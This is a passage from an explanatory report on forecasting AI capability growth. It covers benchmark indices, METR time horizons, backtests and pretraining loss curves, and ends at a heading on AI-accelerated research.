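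Some newer forecasting models use measurements of AI systems instead of comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one that forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used time horizons, the lengths of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, to set the effective compute required. Forecasters still have to guess what length of task an AI must handle before it can replace an engineer, but they can check each new AI system's progress towards that length.

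## How are trends in measured ability projected forward?

Forecasters can also make projections without using compute. They measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. This avoids guessing how much compute an ability requires, but it needs a measure that, unlike an ordinary benchmark score, keeps working as models improve.

Constant progress can look like a slowdown or a speed-up in benchmark scores, depending on where a model starts. Suppose that each year's progress triples the odds that a model answers a question correctly (an invented rate). A model that starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, scores 75% a year later, then 90%, then 96%, so its yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to 6. A model that starts at 1% scores 3% a year later, then 8%, then 21%, so its yearly gain grows. Once a benchmark saturates, it can't show further improvement.

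Forecasters have two main ways to keep measuring progress once a benchmark saturates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can replace easier ones. METR grades tasks by how long they take a person, a measure with no upper limit.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the statistical model that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. It relates a model's score on a benchmark to three quantities:

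Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

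Ability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them by fitting a model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. If no difficulty were fixed, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well.

Models that took tests from two different periods connect the old results to the new ones. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

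| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no result |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | no result | 50% |

A score of 88% puts the middle model 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and 12% puts it 2 units below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 4 units more able than the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the gap would be only 3 units. With real data, the slopes have to be estimated too, which requires a lot of overlap in the benchmarks that models are tested on, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The newest benchmarks are the least reliable for linking models. Most models score near zero on them, and the researchers think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

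On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it does not require progress to be linear. Extending the linear trend gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

Epoch AI publishes the index in different units. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 5 points above the previous high of 169, or about four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

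A single ability score can't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Ho and colleagues compared their ability index with METR's time horizons to put gains in ability in practical terms. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. An extrapolation of the index can therefore be converted into a forecast of time horizons.

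### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR describes how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours.

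METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, its length is 4 hours. These people are new to the project, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

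Next, an AI agent (a model with tools such as a command line) attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for 16 hours.

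The curve smooths over large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours by METR's original estimate. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's January 2026 estimates show how quickly the horizon has grown and how uncertain each figure is. The last row is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

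| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting program, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised time horizon for Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours. The correction is much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty interval. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left too few failures to locate the limit of its ability precisely. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon has no upper limit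 in principle, but a finite set of tasks can't measure it well once models solve nearly all of them.

METR released an update with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is now about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

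### A year's forecast from 16 hours

The forecast depends heavily on which doubling time the forecaster extends. METR's task set gives several, according to the year in which the fit begins. Starting from 16 hours, they lead to these horizons a year later:

| Basis | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 275 hours |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 161 hours |
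| Models since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 110 hours |
| Models since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 58 hours |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although 196 days is closer to six and a half. Using a full seven months would give a projection of 52 hours. The interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone gives projections from 77 to 170 hours.

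The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's earlier task set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

Errors in the starting level affect the forecast less than errors in the doubling time. To get from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon has to double seven times. This takes 25 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 45 months if it is 196 days. If the true starting level is 32 hours, the forecast date is earlier by only one doubling time, which is 3.6 months in the faster case and about six and a half months in the slower one.

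That is reassuring, because METR knows little about how long some of its tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts and poorly measured tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at 3.6 months per doubling would shift a forecast date by about four months. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

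A year of data now allows a rough check of these trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the best measured horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The actual figure was about 40 hours. Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives 18 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 35 with the 131-day one and 86 with the 89-day one. The 7.6-fold yearly growth implied by Ho and colleagues' formula gives 38. The trend fitted to all the data was therefore too slow, while the trend fitted to the most recent data was too fast. This is only one outcome, and METR changed its tasks during the period, so the close match with Ho and colleagues' figure may be partly luck.

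### Backtests on benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts can be tested on a larger scale because many models have published scores. Apollo Research compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The researchers divided the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the earlier groups to predict the scores of each later one.

Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some methods go straight from there to the benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The others first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line and then convert that into a score. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. Another is a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for leading models, in percentage points:

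| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date. Apollo Research suggests this is because the date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, whereas a compute figure leaves out the algorithms. But each group contained few leading models, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

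The combined score comes from a 2024 method that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto called observational scaling laws, which uses public models from many developers instead of training a new series. A single combination of benchmark scores captured about 80% of the differences between models. Within one family of models, this combined score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped curve converts it into a score on any particular test. When Apollo Research applied the curve to models' true combined scores, the error was 6.8 points across all models, so even a perfect forecast of general ability would leave some error in the benchmark score. A forecaster also has to test a new family on several benchmarks before applying the method to it.

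In early 2025, Apollo Research then used the Elo-based method to forecast how well agents would do on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that by January 2026 agents with a simple set-up would solve 54% of the tasks and the best agents would solve 87%. The best scores developers had reported by then were a little above 80%, so the higher forecast was slightly too optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues asked how well the best models with a given amount of pretraining compute can perform after further training. They fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of models at each level of compute, using models from one period of a few months, and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so the best performance at a given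 level of compute improved over time.

Those 2 points measure how many models scored above the curve, not how far above it they scored, so they can't be compared with Apollo Research's 8. An error of 2 points could mean twice as many models beat the curve as expected. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests also covered forecasts only one period ahead, within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. This makes the method useful for a developer with a fixed budget, but the results are weak evidence about models larger than any yet built.

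### Test budgets

The effort put into a test can matter more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Apollo Research's simple set-up, which limited each agent to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public set-up built on the same model solved 62%, with more test-time compute and instructions written for the benchmark. This 29-point difference is larger than any error in the backtest.

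A fixed token limit can also change the apparent rate of progress. In an invented example, an old model has a time horizon of 2 hours and gains nothing from more than a million tokens. A model released a year later reaches 3 hours with a million tokens and 8 hours with ten million. A tester who stops at a million tokens finds a doubling time of about 20 months, while one who allows ten million finds 6 months. Raising the limit with every new model can cause the opposite mistake, because part of the trend then comes from using more tokens on each attempt.

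METR checks whether a model had enough tokens, which reduces the first problem but not the second. A fuller test would show how success changes with the token budget. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done something similar, using fixed token budgets and reporting the total cost.

The software used to run the test also has some effect on the measured time horizon. When METR moved its original tasks to new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes are within the confidence intervals, and some of the difference is due to chance, but o3 did score significantly better on the old software.

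### Could the curve be levelling off?

As with RL runs, a good fit to past data can't rule out a coming slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025. On their curve, growth began to slow on June 6, 2025.

METR's position is that it has seen no slowdown, and that without one the height of an S-curve is mostly guesswork.

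Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two fits minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues used squared errors in minutes. An error of 30 minutes on a model with a two-hour horizon then counts 900 times as much as an error of one minute on a model with a one-minute horizon, so the latest few models almost entirely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The S-curve has a much smaller error in minutes, but METR did not fit its line to minimise that error.

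Later models exceeded the ceiling that this S-curve implied. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its bend. METR's estimates for models from around the date of the bend were roughly 100 to 140 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 9, 2026. Eleven days later, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

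Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make one. Their second model does this better than their first. It treats a time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only as long as new methods keep arriving. In their fit, gains from reasoning begin to slow in June 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown, but five months is too short a time to rule one out.

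### Seven systems out of 62

Combining trends in compute with trends in ability would help to decide between such explanations, but there is barely enough public data to do so. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all had compute estimates, but none had time horizons. Most of the closed models had time horizons, but 19 of 27 had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026.

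Much of the evidence also comes from one source. METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted, and those 52 share its tasks and methods. If METR's tasks happen to suit language models, all 52 figures are off in the same direction. Costa's sample is not a full survey, and it includes few measurements from other programmes partly because few exist.

Costa also compared seven models' horizons on METR's old and new task sets. A doubling on the old set corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.6. If the new tasks were harder or easier only by a constant factor, it would have remained a doubling. A forecaster who joins old figures to new ones without a correction would mistake some of this stretch in the scale for faster progress. METR would need about 31 models with results on both sets to detect a stretch half as large.

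### Clean tasks and even odds

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler's recalculation suggests that the sampling problem affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. The objection about realism is harder to answer. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, involve no other people and rarely penalise mistakes. METR agrees that most jobs are messier, and has found that agents do worse on its own messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

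METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Forecasters can't extend the coding trend to such tasks, and no comparable trend exists for them yet.

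Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% chance of success is a low bar. Under the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β at 1 succeeds 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. It hasn't measured the 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones. If β stays constant, METR is right, and the stricter standard only delays each milestone. In this example, going from 50% to 99% divides the horizon by 99. Making up that difference takes between six and seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months each.

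### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Since September 2026, AI companies have published figures on their own researchers' tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used them to check the forecasts. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

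Some of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers don't know the project, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that help to explain the rest. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives these horizons:

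| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% row requires extending the curve well below the tasks the curve was based on. But the result agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes and with his finding that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 50% horizon, meanwhile, doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023.

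The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones. In METR's formula, β fell, which contradicts the assumption that every level of reliability improves at the same rate. It may have fallen because task length explains less of the difficulty in real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecaster who wants to know when people can stop checking an agent's work should therefore extrapolate from the 80% figures for real tasks, which so far cover less than a year.

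## Which kind of training lies behind the recent speed-up?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI estimates the acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so RL is the obvious explanation. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help test this explanation, because they show how far pretraining alone had progressed over the same years.

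### The acceleration of 2024

The dates only loosely fit RL as the explanation. The speed-up's estimated start, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview, and by the end of May the best ECI score had already risen from 127 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 132 (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) without any reasoning models. But the early scores are too uncertain to date the speed-up to within a few months, with an interval of 117 to 130 for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the rise came later, with scores of 135 for o1-preview, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3 in April 2025.

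Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis that, within the same few months that developers increased their use of RL, models also began to write out their reasoning and to use more compute for each answer. The analysis tested four measures of ability, and one of them, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, the exception supports the RL explanation, but it also means that the speed-up was narrower than it appears from the ECI. The ECI and METR's time horizons both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, which suit RL best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

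The acceleration was also mostly OpenAI's. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this point in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | May 2024 to December 2025 | 15 |
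| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 to November 2025 | 14 |

OpenAI's rate more than tripled, while Anthropic's rose by about a fifth, which is too little to distinguish from noise in the early scores. Anthropic sped up later. Its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to a METR estimate reported in Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. METR attributes most of this to AI's help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it is the same RL speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. If so, each company gets the boost once, and forecasters shouldn't expect the rate to keep doubling.

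Pretraining may also have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic credited the unusually large jump of one 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research that it would not describe. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki's November 2026 post for OpenAI gives the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models on its own unpublished code. The figure is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

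Pachocki links these levels to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of reasoning written out step by step. OpenAI developed its reasoning models because GPT-4 could already do this. That history is his best evidence that pretraining creates abilities and RL draws them out. He reports that models showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

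Pachocki's own curve also shows how much pretraining loss leaves out. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, including RL. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Pachocki himself acknowledges that the measure misses gains from written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

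### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, 2026 by publishing his company's loss curve and setting loss against ability. He used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
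| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI score rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140. That is a rise of 10 points in eight months, or about 15 a year, which is close to the 14 points a year that the best ECI score has gained since reasoning models appeared. Post-training could therefore account for the whole trend in this period without any fall in loss.

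This is consistent with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss get about the same scores, because their models were all trained on the same data and tested straight after pretraining. Kaplan's figures show that the relationship no longer holds once developers apply very different amounts of RL.

The evidence from GPT-4.5 is more ambiguous. It had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a rule that limited loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. But GPT-4.5 also scored 10 points above GPT-4o without any reasoning training, which suggests that better pretraining helped a good deal. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. On the AECI,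 GPT-4.5 scored 4 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. RL is well suited to coding, so comparing the two models on coding alone would make pretraining look less useful than it was.

Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of compute, which was not a record, and Kaplan adds that many used far less. Xataka reports METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. That leaves better methods and data as the likely causes, but these could have improved either phase of training. METR had seen a breakdown of Anthropic's progress into compute, data and algorithms, but Anthropic removed it from the published report.

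Pretraining can also improve while the loss curve stays flat. With better methods, a developer can reach the same loss with a smaller model, which needs less compute for both RL and everyday use. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) give the savings in RL compute as one reason developers train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Patel and Han also measured how much published pretraining methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of each year's model design and dataset, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, which implies a combined gain of about 44-fold. Larger models may benefit less from careful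 data selection, so the figure may not apply to them. But if OpenAI used even part of such a gain to make its models smaller, pretraining contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025 in a way its loss curve can't show.

### The steeper fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

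The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take 2.7 years at the first rate and under five months at the second. Neither rate can stay constant for long. At the second rate, 0.156 a year, the loss would reach zero in less than five years, which is impossible for text that isn't fully predictable.

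The slower rate is also an average of two very different periods. By Epoch AI's release dates, the loss fell by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The fall in 2026 is therefore about twice as fast as the earlier fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and much faster only in comparison with the flat period that followed. Other choices of period give forecasts between METR's two:

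| Period used for the rate | Fall in loss a year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026, METR's fit | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| GPT-4 to November 2026, average | 0.041 | 1.5 years |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 9 months |
| Since February 2026, METR's fit | 0.156 | 4.6 months |

The second row is the most useful if OpenAI was catching up in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, gw (2026) argues that METR should have discussed this explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. In about March 2026, it released a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have scaled up a few more times in quick succession, using compute it already had. gw offers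 this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

Pachocki similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

If the fall was mostly catching up, it should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. If research has become faster in a lasting way, the fall should stay steep. The published data show no slowdown yet. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, left out of METR's fit, that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. But the steep part of the curve covers less than a year, so it is too early to choose between the two explanations.

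### Problems with the loss data

OpenAI's use of its internal codebase as test text at least makes memorisation unlikely. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that the codebase isn't on the internet.

The tokenizer is a bigger worry. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose, for illustration, the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 per token rather than 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of more than 0.05, even though the chart looks flat. This could change the account of 2023 and 2024, but it wouldn't affect Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with later models. It also couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

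Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Every model is scored on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them and mostly cancels out when they are compared. But using the same code does not correct for an unrepresentative test set. For example, a developer who adds more code to the training data will lower the model's loss on company code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data make their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. Patel and Han did not use loss in their experiment because the models were trained on different data.

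The lowest possible loss on this code is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how much a given fall matters. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, the loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger increase in ability. If so, a forecaster could mistake a flattening loss curve for a slowdown in progress.

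Loss can also fail completely as a measure of ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. Nobody would train such a model by accident, and there is no sign that OpenAI's figures contain anything similar. The example matters more for a limit on loss, because such a limit would give developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are.

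### RL, pretraining or both?

The evidence favours RL, and the longer reasoning it made useful, as the source of the speed-up in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their models quickly while pretraining loss hardly fell, so lower loss can't explain the faster progress. Pretraining did provide the starting point, and it may have made the models cheaper to train further.

The evidence for 2026 is less clear. If lower loss directly raised ability, the steep fall in loss should have produced a second acceleration, at least at OpenAI. But nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores, in 2024. The industry's best score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, a gain of 20 points, which is about 40% above the trend of 14. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast during that year, yet Anthropic holds the latest record.

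GPT-4.5 allows another rough check. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. If the lower loss accounted for all 10 points, the fall in loss from o3's 0.902 to 0.76 should add about 50 points at the same rate. But the best ECI score rose by only 27 points between o3 and November 2026, and further RL must account for some of that. Either the lower loss explains only part of GPT-4.5's lead, or the same fall in loss adds fewer points for a model that has already had a lot of RL.

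Alternatively, gains from RL may have begun to shrink in 2026, because its compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months, while better pretraining made up the difference. Ability could then have kept rising at nearly the old rate even though its main source had changed. Public data isn't enough to confirm this, because neither company has published its RL compute for each model.

Pachocki's mathematics example doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training either. He reports that important results began to appear when OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, but he doesn't say whether the new model had the same RL as the old one. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because everything about the models was improving at the same time.

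Pretraining and RL probably also strengthen each other. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In an RL step with 512 such problems and 16 attempts at each, it will solve fewer than one problem on average, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A better pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will solve about 76 of the 512 at least once, and RL might then raise its success rate to 50%. Better pretraining alone would have raised the rate to only 1%, and RL alone might have left it near zero. Almost all of the improvement needs both, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

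The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this view on a small scale, since models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Larsen and colleagues, however, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a forecaster who relied on pretraining loss would miss the most important development.

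Giving several pretrained models the same RL and comparing the results would show how much of the gain depends on pretraining. Outsiders can't do this with leading models, but comparable loss figures would be a start. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says this is close to the loss of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two companies' finished models differ widely in ability, the cause must be something that loss on OpenAI's code doesn't measure, such as RL or a different mix of training data.

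## What happens to a forecast when AI speeds up AI research?

The trends described so far come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. Research effort grew as companies hired staff and bought chips. If AI systems now do part of the work, effort can grow faster than the workforce, and the old trend will give dates that are too late. An ability 28 ECI points away is two years off at 14 points a year, but one year off if the rate doubles. A forecaster who sees the rate double still has to judge whether it will keep rising, hold steady or fall back.

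### The feedback loop and its returns parameter

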